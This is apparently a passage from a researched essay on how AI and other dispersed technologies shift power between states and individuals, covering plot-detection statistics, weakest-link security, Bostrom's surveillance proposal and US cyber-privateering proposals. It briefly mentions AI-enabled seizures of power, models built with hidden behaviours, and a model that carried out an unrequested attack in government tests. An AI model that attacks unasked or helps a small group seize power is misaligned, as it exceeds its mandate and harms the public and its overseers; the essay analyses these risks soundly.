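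The framework describes what could go wrong in each direction, but it does not predict which direction a country will take. State and society can also grow stronger together, as Acemoglu and Robinson say they must, so a country could stay in the corridor if AI strengthened both at a similar rate. A country's starting point probably matters a great deal, because a government with good data and loyal officials can put AI to work quickly, while Haiti's government has few such resources.

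Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind, argues in *The Coming Wave* (2023) that AI and synthetic biology will both concentrate and disperse power. He expects some states to become more authoritarian and others to fall apart, while companies and small groups take over government functions.

The two pressures can reinforce each other. When many people can do serious harm, citizens want protection, and a government cannot protect them from unknown attackers without watching a large part of the population. In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered an extreme case, in which somebody discovers a way for almost anyone to destroy a city with ordinary materials. He concluded that only extremely effective policing and surveillance could prevent disaster. Controls can grow even if no attack happens. The White House restrictions of 2026 followed tests of what new models could do, and concern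 about their hacking ability was probably a major reason for them. Controls can also encourage dispersal, because people shut out of the best closed models have more reason to use open-weight ones, which governments can hardly monitor.

Suleyman's two pressures do not necessarily cancel out, since one adds to a government's power over its citizens and the other reduces its ability to stop attackers. People could then live under close surveillance and still be unsafe. Dispersed violence strengthens a state only if the state is able to respond, as the American state was after 2001. In Haiti, such violence also raised the demand for protection, but much of the response came from foreign soldiers, private contractors and self-defence groups.

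### What exists and what is still a forecast

These mechanisms rest on very different amounts of evidence.

| Mechanism | Evidence by late 2026 | What still has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces taxpayers, officials and soldiers | Governments use AI mostly for routine analysis | AI earns most income and does most of the state's work |
| A few people seize power | Researchers have built simple hidden behaviours, and models hack well in tests | Armies field large autonomous forces, or one project gains a long lead |
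| Governments watch everyone | Police in several countries already use AI surveillance | Analysis becomes cheap and accurate enough to cover whole populations |
| Owners of chips and money dominate | Few firms can train the best models or make the chips | Their lead lasts despite open-weight copies |
| Companies overtake states | Companies have controlled access and refused a government's terms | They can withstand governments that use force or law against them |

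Governments can buy AI models much faster than they can change how their offices work, which is a reason to doubt the forecasts about officials and soldiers. Bullock and colleagues report that an American government inventory begun in 2023 listed more than 1,000 uses of AI, but most processed data or supported human decisions. They also describe a trial in which software identified fake firms for a tax department. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the department was slow to act because it had no clear procedure for following up.

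Armies adopt new technology faster in wartime, as Myanmar's did with drones. Forethought expects militaries to be cautious about full autonomy, but also expects competition between them to produce rushed decisions. Slow adoption in peacetime therefore offers little protection in a war, when soldiers are most useful to a ruler and their refusal to obey would matter most.

Rivals can also restrain one another. Forethought accepts that a small group would struggle to take over if everyone had similar AI, and several companies were close to the frontier of AI in late 2026. According to onepercentrule, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that any state trying to dominate AI alone would face sabotage by its rivals, a threat they compare to nuclear deterrence. But Chinese sabotage of an American project would not protect Americans from their own president, and a government that fears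 a rival has a good excuse to centralise power.

Open-weight models give more people access to advanced AI. If they continue to trail the best closed models by only months, no ruler can keep an advantage in software for long. Opponents could use open models to expose corruption, secure their messages and find flaws in government systems. But a dictator can download the same models, run them on more chips, and apply them to the tax, phone and camera records that only a government holds. Open models also don't restore the leverage of workers or soldiers whom the state no longer needs.

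A ruler who replaced people with AI would still depend on the company that trained the models, the engineers who maintained them, and supplies of chips and electricity that his rivals might cut off. He would also have to trust the systems. After GPT-6 Astra's unrequested attack in AISI's tests, a general might hesitate to put such an agent in command of armed robots. Developers may make AI more obedient, but that would also make it more useful for a coup.

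## Are centralised agencies badly suited to dispersed threats?

The argument that empowering individuals weakens the state depends on the claim that governments provide security through a few hierarchies, which cannot stop large numbers of scattered attackers. If this claim is wrong, a government might cope with empowered individuals by doing more of what it already does.

### Where central agencies fall short

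Officials do not control most of the places where an attack with these technologies would begin. Wittes noted that much of the internet traffic into and out of the United States, including the government's own, runs over private lines, and that the government employs only a fraction of the people capable of advanced biology. FitzGerald and Parziale (2017), in *As technology goes democratic, nations lose military control*, attribute this lack of control to a change in funding. Governments funded the most important technologies for much of the twentieth century and so had a large say in their use, but developers now serve hundreds of millions of ordinary customers.

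Finding the culprit can also be slow. Besides the seven-year anthrax inquiry, Wittes cites a 1984 salmonella outbreak in Oregon, which investigators took a year to recognise as a deliberate attack by followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh. An attacker who expects to stay anonymous has little reason to fear punishment. But much of the difficulty arises because germs cause illness days after release and the result looks like a natural outbreak. A less centralised government would have faced the same difficulty.

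Governments also struggle to hire. On Hidden Forces, Miles Taylor said that the average AI engineer earned close to $500,000 a year, perhaps a million including shares, while an experienced federal official at grade GS-13 earned about $150,000. He was speaking from memory, and his average probably describes the leading companies better than the whole profession. He also said that agencies had been very slow to let staff use language models, and that officials who read classified reports all day come to think they know more than the people building the technology. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests the strongest models, suggests that a government can still recruit capable people when it makes the effort.

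Smaller authorities would mostly do worse on pay. Taylor himself pointed out that a typical American community has perhaps a couple of detectives, who investigate burglaries and could not identify a new pathogen. Giving powers to local authorities would not solve the problem of borders either, since a hacker who crosses three countries also crosses hundreds of towns. Of these complaints, only the one about limits on what officials can see clearly favours spreading the work among more people.

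### How plots came to light

*The Plots that Failed* (Dahl, 2011) covers 176 unsuccessful plots and attacks against American targets between 1987 and October 2010. Outside intervention, mostly by police and intelligence services, stopped 128 of them before the plotters could attempt anything. The table shows what helped to stop those 128. Some plots appear in more than one row.

| What helped to stop the plot | 89 domestic plots | 39 overseas plots |
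|---|---|---|
| Informants, undercover agents and tips from the public | 66 | 14 |
| Intercepted communications | 11 | 6 |
| Intelligence or security operations abroad | 7 | 22 |
| Interrogation of detainees | 7 | 4 |
| Chance encounters with police | 8 | 1 |
| Other police work | 6 | 2 |
| Public threats by the plotters | 5 | 0 |

Human sources helped in nearly three quarters of the domestic cases and interception in about one in eight. Intelligence and security operations mattered most overseas, where Americans cannot rely on their own police. Dahl studied only failed plots, so he could not tell whether tips and informants were just as common in plots that succeeded. His data also omit plots that were foiled in secret, so they probably understate the value of interception.

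In January 2006 a group of men in New Jersey took a video of their weapons training to an electronics shop to have it copied. A shop assistant called the police, who passed the video to state officials and then to the FBI. The FBI placed two informants in the group and watched it for 15 months, until two of the men tried to buy machine guns for an attack on the Fort Dix army base. A shop assistant noticed the danger, but no shop or small police department could have run the FBI's operation.

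Strom, Hollywood and colleagues (2011), in *Building on Clues*, identified the source of the first clue in 68 foiled plots between 1999 and 2009. Federal police supplied it in 20 cases, the public in 20, state and local police in 15, and intelligence agencies in 13. Federal bodies therefore supplied the first clue in 33 cases, and the public and state and local police in 35. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research organisation, credited intelligence and law enforcement with foiling 47 of 50 Islamist-inspired plots after September 2001, and luck or the public with foiling three. Much of the gap probably arises because *Building on Clues* counted who first noticed each plot, whereas Heritage counted who stopped it. In the Fort Dix case, for example, a shop assistant noticed the plot and the FBI stopped it. The National Institute of Justice's *Protecting Against Mass Attacks*, which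 draws on more than 600 plots, credits public reporting with preventing almost two thirds of the foiled plots it highlights.

Collecting more data centrally seems to have added fairly little. The sociologist Kurzman calculated that the National Security Agency's surveillance programmes had helped disrupt about 10% of the domestic plots by Muslim Americans in his data. Most of the plots came to light through tips, informants and other ordinary police methods. The New America Foundation argued that officials had enough information but did not understand or share it well. Dahl disagrees. He argues that agencies seldom stop plots by piecing together scattered clues, and that they need precise information about a particular group, which usually comes from people close to it. If New America is right, the obvious remedy is to pool files, but if Dahl is right, agencies would do better with more officers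 and better contacts on the ground.

All these counts come from a period with few attackers. Strom and colleagues found about eight plots a year, including those that went ahead. If each needed 15 months of investigation, as Fort Dix did, about ten investigations would be open at any time. At a hundred plots a year, about 125 would be open, and agencies would have to drop some and might fail to stop those plots. Police typically gave lower priority to attacks on property by animal rights and environmental groups, and they foiled none of the more than 135 that the study left out.

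People who act alone are harder to stop, even when there are few of them. Nearly 30% of plots by individuals reached execution, compared with 16% of plots by groups. If 20 people know about a plot and each has a 10% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 88%. If only three people know, it is 27%. An AI model that replaced accomplices would leave even fewer people who could report the plot, and nobody can monitor a model that runs on the attacker's own computer.

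### What happens when police forces merge

Studies of ordinary policing come closer to testing centralisation itself, although none concerns terrorism. Blesse and Diegmann (2022) compared places that lost their local police station with similar places and found that reported car theft rose after the closures. In 2017 and 2018, London's police merged 32 borough units into 12. Dominguez and Kirchmaier found that the number of officers stayed the same but some posts moved from senior management to the front line. Calls about crime and public safety fell, particularly in poorer areas. People might have stopped bothering to call, but surveys did not show that the public's view of the police had worsened overall.

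The results are compatible if outcomes depend on how many officers people meet rather than how many headquarters the police have. Closing a station removes police from a neighbourhood, whereas the changes in London mainly removed managers.

Visible policing also has limits. Bindler and Hjalmarsson, in *The Impact of the First Professional Police Forces on Crime*, studied the creation of London's Metropolitan Police in 1829, the first force tasked with deterring crime. Robbery fell and stayed lower, but homicide and burglary did not, probably because robbers work in the street, where a patrol can see them. Somebody growing bacteria in a spare room, like a burglar, is harder for a patrol to see.

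### Weakest links and best shots

Whether many small protectors can do the job of one large one depends on how their efforts combine. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described cases where individual contributions do not simply add up. In weakest-link security the least careful participant determines how safe everyone is, and in best-shot security a single success protects everyone.

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the distinction to computer systems and illustrates it with city walls. If the enemy will climb over the lowest stretch of a wall, extra height anywhere else is useless. If a city has several walls, one behind another, only the highest matters. In the ordinary case, a wall's strength depends on everyone's combined effort.

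In Varian's model, each participant weighs the value they place on a working system, v, against the cost of each unit of effort, c. If effort x gives the system a probability 1 − e⁻ˣ of working, a participant acting alone adds effort until the gain from one more unit equals its cost, when v × e⁻ˣ = c. The system then works with probability 1 − c/v. A bank with a c/v of 0.05 would choose a 95% probability, and a small supplier with a c/v of 0.4 would choose 60%.

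If one success is enough, the system works 95% of the time, because the bank does all the work and the supplier relies on it. If both have to be careful, it works at most 60% of the time, since the bank gains nothing by doing more than the supplier. If a third company joins with a c/v of 0.7, the system that needs only one success is no less reliable, but the maximum for the system that needs everyone to be careful falls to 30%. Varian concludes that as more participants join, a system gets less reliable when it depends on the least careful of them and more reliable when their efforts add up. The loss of reliability comes from differences between participants, and in his model a thousand identical companies would be as reliable as two.

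Weakest-link and best-shot security need different help from government. In a weakest-link system everyone has some reason to match the others, because slacking brings the whole system down. In a best-shot system most people can leave the work to somebody else. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found in laboratory games that players free rode least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule. This supports public funding for research, since a company that develops a vaccine for a disease nobody has yet may never sell a dose.

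Varian's solution to the weakest-link problem is a standard of "due care", under which anyone who falls below the required level of care pays for the damage. Money alone does not solve the problem, and neither does making one party pay for every failure. If the bank had to compensate the supplier for each breakdown, the supplier would have no reason to be careful, and the system needs both of them to be. Somebody with authority over all the participants has to set the required level and enforce it.

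Varian also added an attacker to the model. If the defender's cost, relative to what he stands to gain, is lower than the attacker's, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep him away. If the attacker's relative cost is lower, the defender has to make the greatest effort he can and still faces attacks. Cheap hacking tools lower the attacker's relative cost and the threat of prison raises it, but private defenders cannot lawfully imprison anyone.

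### A thousand sites and a thousand laboratories

Suppose a thousand sites each have a 0.1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Now suppose a thousand laboratories each have a 1% chance of finding a countermeasure to a new disease. The chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or over 99.99%. The sites as a group are the ones to worry about, even though a single site is only a tenth as likely to fail as a single laboratory is to succeed.

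In biology, the sites and the laboratories are often the same places. A government could reduce the risk of accidents by letting fewer laboratories work on dangerous germs, or by making every laboratory that does this work more careful.

| Policy | Chance of no failure in a year | Chance of at least one countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 laboratories, each with a 0.1% risk | 37% | over 99.99% |
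| Only 100 laboratories, same risk | 90% | 63% |
| 1,000 laboratories, each with a 0.01% risk | 90% | over 99.99% |

Closing 900 laboratories protects against accidents as well as making every laboratory ten times as careful, but it loses more than a third of the chance of a cure. This favours minimum safety rules over concentrating research in fewer laboratories, provided the rules don't slow the research much. Wittes doubted that the harshest rules would meet this condition, and expected restrictions on research to hold back honest scientists more than criminals.

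These sums assume that each failure or success is independent, which is often false. If all thousand sites run the same software, and that software has a 0.1% chance of a disastrous flaw each year, the chance of a year without failure rises to 99.9%, but a failure hits every site at once. Sharing a supplier therefore makes failures much rarer and much larger, while the expected number of failed sites stays at one a year.

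Shared ideas weaken the laboratories in a similar way. If a thousand of them pursue only ten different approaches, and each approach has a 1% chance of working, the chance of success is under 10%. Central coordination can reduce this duplication. In 2020 researchers around the world registered well over a hundred trials of hydroxychloroquine against Covid, many of them too small to show whether the drug worked. Within months, one large British trial, RECOVERY, found that it did not help hospital patients and that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, did. But a central body that backs the wrong approach can lead every laboratory into the same mistake.

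Attackers also choose their targets. A thousand sites with an average risk of 0.1% may include a few at far higher risk, and a tool such as ARTEX lets an attacker search for them.

### Do defenders outnumber attackers?

Wittes's main reason for hope was that "the good guys so vastly outnumber the bad guys". He wrote that a single scientist could do nothing to stop a Soviet nuclear attack, but can help to cure a disease, notice a dangerous experiment or report a colleague. Programmers who publish their code for anyone to inspect say that with enough eyeballs all bugs are shallow, and Wittes borrowed the saying. He also recalled seeing a thief snatch a woman's purse in New York in the 1970s. Perhaps ten passers-by, including his father, chased the man for ten blocks and held him for the police.

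The numbers argument works where one defender's success protects the rest, as when someone designs a vaccine or finds a software flaw. Even then, people have to get the vaccine or install the repair. As Taylor put it, he cannot share his immunity over a video call. Smallpox disappeared only when vaccination had reached every country where it still spread, and the last natural case was in Somalia in 1977.

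People who are able to look for problems also don't always do so. The Heartbleed flaw sat for two years in encryption code that much of the web relied on and anyone could read, until researchers found it in 2014. A case from 2024 supports Wittes better. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logging in to a computer took half a second too long, and traced the delay to a back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool included in many versions of Linux. One curious person had protected a large number of systems, but the attacker had got in by spending more than two years winning the trust of the tool's overworked volunteer maintainer.

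Having many participants makes defence harder when one careless participant is enough to let a threat through. Companies that make DNA to order check requests against lists of dangerous germs, but someone they refuse needs only one supplier anywhere that doesn't check. Wittes describes how Larry Wayne Harris, a member of the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, ordered plague bacteria on the notepaper of an invented laboratory. The company sent them, a mistake that could have been fatal. One worried employee made up for it by calling the federal disease agency, and investigators found the bacteria.

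Some defenders are also potential attackers. The FBI's suspect in the anthrax case worked in the government's own biodefence programme, so hiring more scientists to study dangerous germs adds people who might steal a sample as well as people who might find a cure. The federal background checks that followed the anthrax letters had barred 208 people by 2009, or about 0.6% of those checked. Wittes gives a rate a hundred times smaller, apparently because he misplaced the decimal point. Such checks catch people with a criminal record, but they would miss a trusted employee who later decided to attack.

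### Dividing the work

Minimum rules benefit most from central authority, because a rule fails if it leaves out the worst supplier. Some of these rules need to apply across borders, since a buyer can order DNA from abroad. Shared standards also make it easier to pass on information. The United States has more than 17,000 police agencies, and when Strom and colleagues interviewed officials, they found no uniform format for reports of suspicious activity and no systematic way of reviewing them. Officers tended to pass anything faintly suspicious up the chain and seldom heard what became of it.

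A central standard can spread a mistake just as widely. The federal guide to suspicious activity concentrated on behaviour such as photographing unusual sites, yet reports of possible surveillance first revealed only one of the 68 foiled plots, while reports of a specific plot first revealed 29. Storing data centrally carries a similar risk. In 2015 the American government disclosed that hackers had stolen the background-check records of 21.5 million people from a single agency.

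Gathering intelligence abroad, running long undercover operations and making arrests all need large organisations, and shops, universities and small towns are least able to do this work. Companies with enough staff can repair their own systems faster than an agency could. Research benefits from many teams with different ideas, but also from central funding and, for large trials, central organisation.

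Detection is the part of security work that depends most on people outside government, and the part that officials can most easily damage. According to Strom and colleagues, tips from the public and informants thwarted about 40% of the plots they studied, and profiling people by race, religion or ideology puts that cooperation at risk. RAND's *Key Takeaways for Preventing Attacks* likewise advises police to build trust with the public so that people report what they see. An agency that responds to scattered threats by watching whole communities may gain a lot of data but lose tips from people who would otherwise have come forward.

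## How could security institutions be reorganised, and what has been tried?

A government that faces scattered attackers can tighten its own control, leave more of the work to others, or let others act under its rules. Each choice depends on different assumptions about people and the state.

| Strategy | What it assumes | What it costs | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central control of a technology or its users | A government can find nearly everyone who would misuse it | Surveillance, and research that never happens | Rulers abuse the powers, or one failure exposes everybody |
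| Distributed security | Enough capable people will protect others without orders | Duplicated effort, and worse protection in poorer places | People leave the work to others, or use force for their own ends |
| Mixed arrangements | A government can write rules for private and local defenders and enforce them | Training, licences and inspection | Nobody clearly answers for mistakes |

### Central control and the vulnerable world hypothesis

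Nick Bostrom's 2019 argument for far-reaching surveillance is the best-known case for central control. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a white ball is a technology that does great good and a black ball is one that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world gets much better at policing and governing itself. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* gives his threshold for devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, now more than 1.2 billion people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

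Bostrom considers gentler remedies and finds them too weak for a weapon that almost anyone could make. He thinks stopping all invention would itself be a catastrophe. He favours having governments slow the most dangerous research and speed up protective research, but this only buys time if attack stays easier than defence. Censorship fails once somebody else rediscovers the method, and punishment does not deter a person who expects to die.

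Reducing the number of would-be attackers also reduces the risk by a smaller proportion. Suppose a million people would use such a weapon, and devastation would take an unknown number of them, from one to a million. If the number needed is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range, halving the number of attackers removes only about 5% of the risk, because it helps only if the number needed is between half a million and a million.

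Bostrom therefore turns to preventive policing, which means catching people while they are still preparing an attack. He imagines that everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, that software interprets the recordings, and that officers step in when it raises an alarm. He estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, or under 1% of world output. If 100 people a year attempted a devastating attack, the police would have to stop all but about one attempt in 14,000 to give the world an even chance of getting through a century without one succeeding.

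Policing in most countries would not be enough, since a single government that refused to watch its citizens could become a haven for attackers. Bostrom concludes that the world would also need an authority able to make every state comply. The same authority could restrain states that might otherwise have strong reasons to use a new weapon first.

He admits that all this could entrench a despot, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to correct it. He doesn't say whether the benefits outweigh these dangers, but he expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With AI, a small group that took over a system of universal surveillance might also need very few helpers to keep it.

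Critics disagree about how likely a black ball is. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) doubted that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and warned against relying too much on governance. *The Adaptability Dividend* (2025), an essay from AEI, a conservative research organisation, calls the surveillance option a brittle "Zero-Tolerance State". It points out that mass surveillance failed to prevent the attacks in Boston and Paris, and recommends early warning, spare capacity in essential services and defences spread among millions of people.

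The attacks that surveillance missed do not show how many it stopped. The essay also credits the Covid vaccines to private companies, although governments paid for much of the development and promised to buy the doses. More importantly, a society can adapt only if it survives the first attack. Bostrom's argument concerns technologies that would make the first attack unsurvivable, and nobody has yet shown that such a technology exists.

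*Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, a forum post, accepts Bostrom's worry and argues further that where no defence is possible, the only remedy is for one authority to stop others from getting the weapon. It adds that even selfish rulers could cheaply give everyone a comfortable life. A reader replied that rulers also enjoy dominating people, and that the spread of cheap offensive weapons is desirable because ordinary people gained political weight when a peasant with a gun could kill a knight. History gives this view little support, since armed villagers in Japan and Europe gained no share in government. A weapon that kills a whole city is also a poor tool for bargaining, because any one of its owners can use it without the others' consent.

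Wittes found in 2010 that milder controls on biology face legal and practical obstacles. American courts have almost never let the government block a publication in advance. A judge did so in 1979 over a magazine article about building a nuclear bomb, but the magazine eventually published it. A publication ban would also not reach foreign journals, conferences or emails.

He thought licensing was more promising. Americans already need a licence to operate an amateur radio, and he saw no constitutional right to make germs in private. But licensing works best if officials compare laboratory records with other data, such as what scientists buy and which groups they join. The government would then run continual background checks on a whole profession.

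### Handing the work to others

Wittes expected many actors to share the work of security, as in a distributed application, where many networked computers share a task that no single one could manage. He favours a strong presidency and did not welcome this, writing that "power to the people" had always sounded to him like gridlock at best and mob rule at worst. He thought it would happen anyway, without any change to the constitution, as officials found that others were better placed to act.

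In his model the government pays for research on infectious disease, sets priorities and encourages useful habits. Scientists learn to ask questions when a colleague's work looks odd. Makers of genetic parts could add identifying tags to them, much as most colour laser printers mark each page so that investigators can trace counterfeit money.

Encouraging people to watch each other has a poor record. In 2002 the Bush administration proposed Operation TIPS, which would have asked workers such as postmen and utility staff to report suspicious activity. Wittes says it came across as a "Big Brotheresque" spying programme, and Congress banned it. Suspicion also falls unevenly. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department's China Initiative pursued academics over undisclosed links with China, and several cases collapsed after damaging careers.

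Miles Taylor wants a similar spread of responsibility, starting with disease. On the Hidden Forces podcast, he ranked threats by whether somebody has a "kill switch". A carmaker can shut down hijacked cars and an operator can disconnect a network, but a new pathogen may spread for months before anyone has a vaccine. He therefore wants a network of local communities that can identify and contain new germs, with spending on the scale that followed September 2001. He had earlier helped reorganise the Department of Homeland Security around biological threats, which took billions of dollars and almost a decade, and he doubts that the result is close to enough.

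The cost would fall hardest on small places. A laboratory able to recognise a new virus needs trained staff every day, even if it finds nothing for twenty years. A town that pays for one protects its neighbours too, so each town has a reason to let another pay. National funding could solve this, but the money, and probably the standards, would then come from central government.

Taylor suggests that every organisation will need its own AI defences to protect its computers, "potentially to include hack back capabilities" that disable an attacker's agents. He compares this to expecting a householder to hold off a burglar for five or ten minutes until the police arrive. He does not say who would license the defenders or what would happen when they hit the wrong target.

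Private retaliation against cyberattacks would often hit innocent people's computers, because attackers usually work through machines they have taken over. If automated defences struck back 10,000 times a year and chose the right machine 95% of the time, they would still hit the wrong one 500 times. American law still forbids such retaliation. IR Global's *Is The Cyber Posse A Good Idea?* (2026) notes that the White House cyber strategy of March 2026 promised to "unleash the private sector", but that a strategy cannot amend a criminal statute.

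Coordination without hacking back is already common. On 30 November 2026 the FBI began Countershift, a 90-day campaign that advises organisations to decide in advance who can act in an emergency and to rehearse working through an outage, according to MeriTalk's *FBI Launches 90-Day Countershift Cyber Defense Campaign*. Companies organise themselves too. Business News This Week's *Alliance for Critical Infrastructure Adds Six Sector CEOs*, a press release, describes a group of nearly 50 large firms that shares advice and added chief executives from six more industries in November. Both efforts fit Wittes's prediction well, but neither can compel a careless supplier to change, and a system that depends on its weakest link is no safer until that supplier does.

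### Letters of marque and companies that hack

The American constitution lets Congress grant letters of marque, which authorise private citizens to attack and seize enemy property. President Madison issued more than 500 during the War of 1812, mostly for raids on British merchant ships, according to KSL's *Mike Lee runs bill allowing American hackers to target foreign cyberthreats*. Many privateers turned to piracy, especially in peacetime. European powers agreed to abolish privateering in 1856. The United States did not sign the agreement, but it has not used the power since.

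Republicans in Congress want to revive privateering. In August 2025 Representative David Schweikert introduced a bill against "scam farms", compounds that defraud people by phone and online, many of them in South-East Asia. *Modern-day privateers* (Combs, 2026) quotes a supporter who compares the plan to bug bounties, which companies pay to people who find flaws in their products. But bug hunters have the owner's permission, which privateers would not. Traffickers also force many scam-farm workers to make the calls, and a physical raid could endanger them.

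Senator Mike Lee followed with two bills, both sent to the Senate's foreign relations committee. The U.S. Senate's *Cartel Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act of 2025* (2025) covers drug cartels, and the U.S. Senate's *Cyber Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act*, introduced in July 2026, covers hackers. By September the hacking bill was "going nowhere", according to *Missed the Marque* (Hardy, 2026). *American Hackers-for-Hire Proposal Sparks Heavy Criticism* (Waterman, 2026) reported in July that a Senate committee had approved a separate proposal, a pilot scheme for private-sector hacking.

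On 12 August, President Trump issued a memorandum, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), without going through Congress. It directs the Justice and Homeland Security departments to let vetted American companies spy on and disrupt foreign criminal groups. The plan differs from Lee's bill in almost every respect, although news reports referred to privateers.

| | Lee's hacking bill | The presidential memorandum |
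|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Congress's power to grant letters of marque | An exception for law enforcement in the computer crime law |
| Targets | Foreign people or groups that the president names on a public register | Foreign criminal groups that no government wholly directs |
| Approval | A letter that specifies operations and targets | Written approval of each operation by federal officials |
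| Limits on harm | No knowing attack on Americans | The programme's directors cannot approve operations likely to kill or seriously injure |
| Reward | A share of what the hackers seize | None specified |
| Bond against misconduct | Compulsory, in an amount the president chooses | Optional, at least $1 million |
| Lawsuits | Nobody can sue over acts the letter expressly authorises | No new immunity |

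Lee's bill copies the privateer's bond and logbook but leaves out the prize court. In 1812 a captain could not lawfully sell a captured ship until a judge had ruled the capture legal. Under the bill, the president alone decides who is a threat, and people harmed by an authorised mistake cannot sue the hackers. The government can take up to 15% of recovered assets and offer informants up to 5%, but it is unclear how the rest is split between the hackers and the people the criminals robbed. If Congress also revived letters of marque for use at sea or on land, the president could let the hackers operate there too.

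Under the memorandum, the government keeps much more control. If a company finds that an operation has strayed onto an American's computer, it must stop and report it. Companies can also take threat information from businesses and local governments, and then propose operations for federal officials to approve. This is fairly close to Wittes's idea of government as coordinator.

Private help against cybercrime is needed. Americans reported losing nearly $21 billion to it in 2025, according to Latina Lista's *New Trump Memo Would Let Private Companies Launch Cyberattacks on Foreign Criminals* (2026), and Hardy cites the view that the FBI has the capacity to pursue only the most important groups. But companies are unlikely to act without payment, because each can free-ride on the others. Suppose a gang costs each of 100 companies $1 million a year, and disabling it would cost $3 million. Together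 the companies would save $97 million in the first year, but a company that paid for the job alone would lose $2 million. Lee's idea of offering a share of the proceeds would solve this for gangs whose money can be seized, but not for those that steal data or sabotage a water plant.

Rewards can also corrupt. Barcelona's authorities paid Joan Rull for finding bombs that he had planted himself. Hackers paid a share of what they seize would have some reason to let a gang grow rich before raiding it.

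Lawyers and companies are wary of the memorandum too. It depends on the law enforcement exception covering a private company, an interpretation no court has tested. In *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, Bailey (2026) thinks that executives of firms large enough to make a difference are unlikely to accept such poorly defined risks. Weinstein, Podair and Saini (2026) warn in *Immunity May Not Protect Gov't-Backed Cyber Operators* that the government's immunity may not extend to its contractors. The security executive Chris Wysopal feared that a company might knock out a hospital's servers by mistake. Microsoft's 2013 operation against the Citadel network of hijacked computers also affected innocent third parties, although Microsoft had gone through the civil courts.

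The operations also create problems with foreign governments. Paul Rosenzweig, a former homeland security official, said they would almost certainly break the laws of the countries where they take place. The memorandum treats a group as independent of its government unless clear intelligence shows otherwise, so companies may attack hackers whom a foreign state protects. Fair Observer's *Why Cyber Privateering Threatens Geopolitical Stability* notes that China revised its law on mobilising civilians for defence 16 days after the memorandum, though the timing does not prove that one caused the other.

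Private security guards have escaped accountability even when working under a government contract. In September 2007, guards from Blackwater, a company the State Department had hired to protect diplomats, killed 17 Iraqi civilians in Nisour Square in Baghdad. A jury convicted four of the guards in 2014, and President Trump pardoned them in 2020.

The memorandum gave officials 60 days, until 11 October, to write operating procedures. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* (2026) had said the effort's success would depend on them. On 15 October the government was still finding people to lead the programme and had not settled how to pay companies or protect them in law (DiMolfetta, *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program*, 2026). It is too early to judge the programme by its results.

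### Local powers under national rules

American police long had almost no lawful way to stop a dangerous drone. A drone legally counts as an aircraft, so shooting one down can be a federal crime, and jamming its signal breaks communications law. Only a few federal departments were allowed to use such methods. The SAFER SKIES Act, which Congress passed in December 2025 as part of the annual defence law, extends this power to state, local and tribal police and to prison services. Their officers must first complete federal training, and they can use only federally approved equipment.

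Congress had already set aside $500 million for state and local counter-drone work, half of it for the Washington area and the eleven states that would host World Cup matches in the summer of 2026. A tournament without a drone attack would be weak evidence that the law works, because nobody knows how many attacks would have been attempted without it.

Poor coordination is a more measurable worry. According to members of Congress, the military used a laser near the Mexican border in February 2026 to shoot down a Customs and Border Protection drone. Thousands of police departments could make such mistakes more often than two federal agencies.

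Police could also misuse the power against people who film them. In 2014 the aviation authorities restricted flights over protests in Ferguson, Missouri, officially for safety, but recordings AP obtained showed the aim was to keep news helicopters away. Drone detectors also intercept signals and can locate the operator, usually without a warrant.

Estonia organises volunteers for cyber defence. In 2007, after the government moved a Soviet war memorial, attackers flooded the websites of its parliament, banks and newspapers with traffic. Specialists from companies and government helped restore the sites, and in 2011 Estonia made this cooperation permanent by creating the cyber unit of the Defence League, a volunteer force under the defence ministry. Members keep their ordinary jobs, pass background checks, and take part in training and exercises. In an emergency they can help under official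 command.

Estonia's volunteer unit gives the state access to skills it could not afford to hire. Members gain training and contacts, which reduces free-riding because volunteers and their employers get something for their time. Estonia has withstood later waves of attacks, but it has also invested heavily in professional defenders, so the volunteers' contribution is hard to isolate. The model may not work as well elsewhere, because Estonia has about 1.4 million people, many specialists know each other, and fear of Russia gives them a common purpose.

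Ukraine took a looser approach in February 2022, when it used a messaging app to ask volunteers anywhere in the world to join an "IT Army". Participants attacked Russian banks and public services as well as government sites. The Red Cross responded in 2023 with rules for civilian hackers that prohibit attacks on civilian targets, and warned that hackers may lose legal protection by joining a war. Estonia's vetting and chain of command avoid most of these problems but also keep its force much smaller.

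### Screening DNA orders and rationing AI models

DNA suppliers began checking their orders voluntarily. When Wittes described the system in 2010, the main firms sold sequences from germs and toxins on a federal list only to customers registered to handle them. He expected the checks to stop amateurs more than skilled attackers, who could use older machines, order short pieces or alter a related sequence.

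In 2009, Ali Nouri and Christopher Chyba proposed building the check into laboratory DNA-making machines, which would update their lists as antivirus software does. Biotechnology executives objected sharply, as technology companies had to back doors in encryption. Wittes thought the idea raised no special constitutional difficulty. But he also thought someone would eventually hack the check, and buyers would turn to suppliers in countries without the rule.

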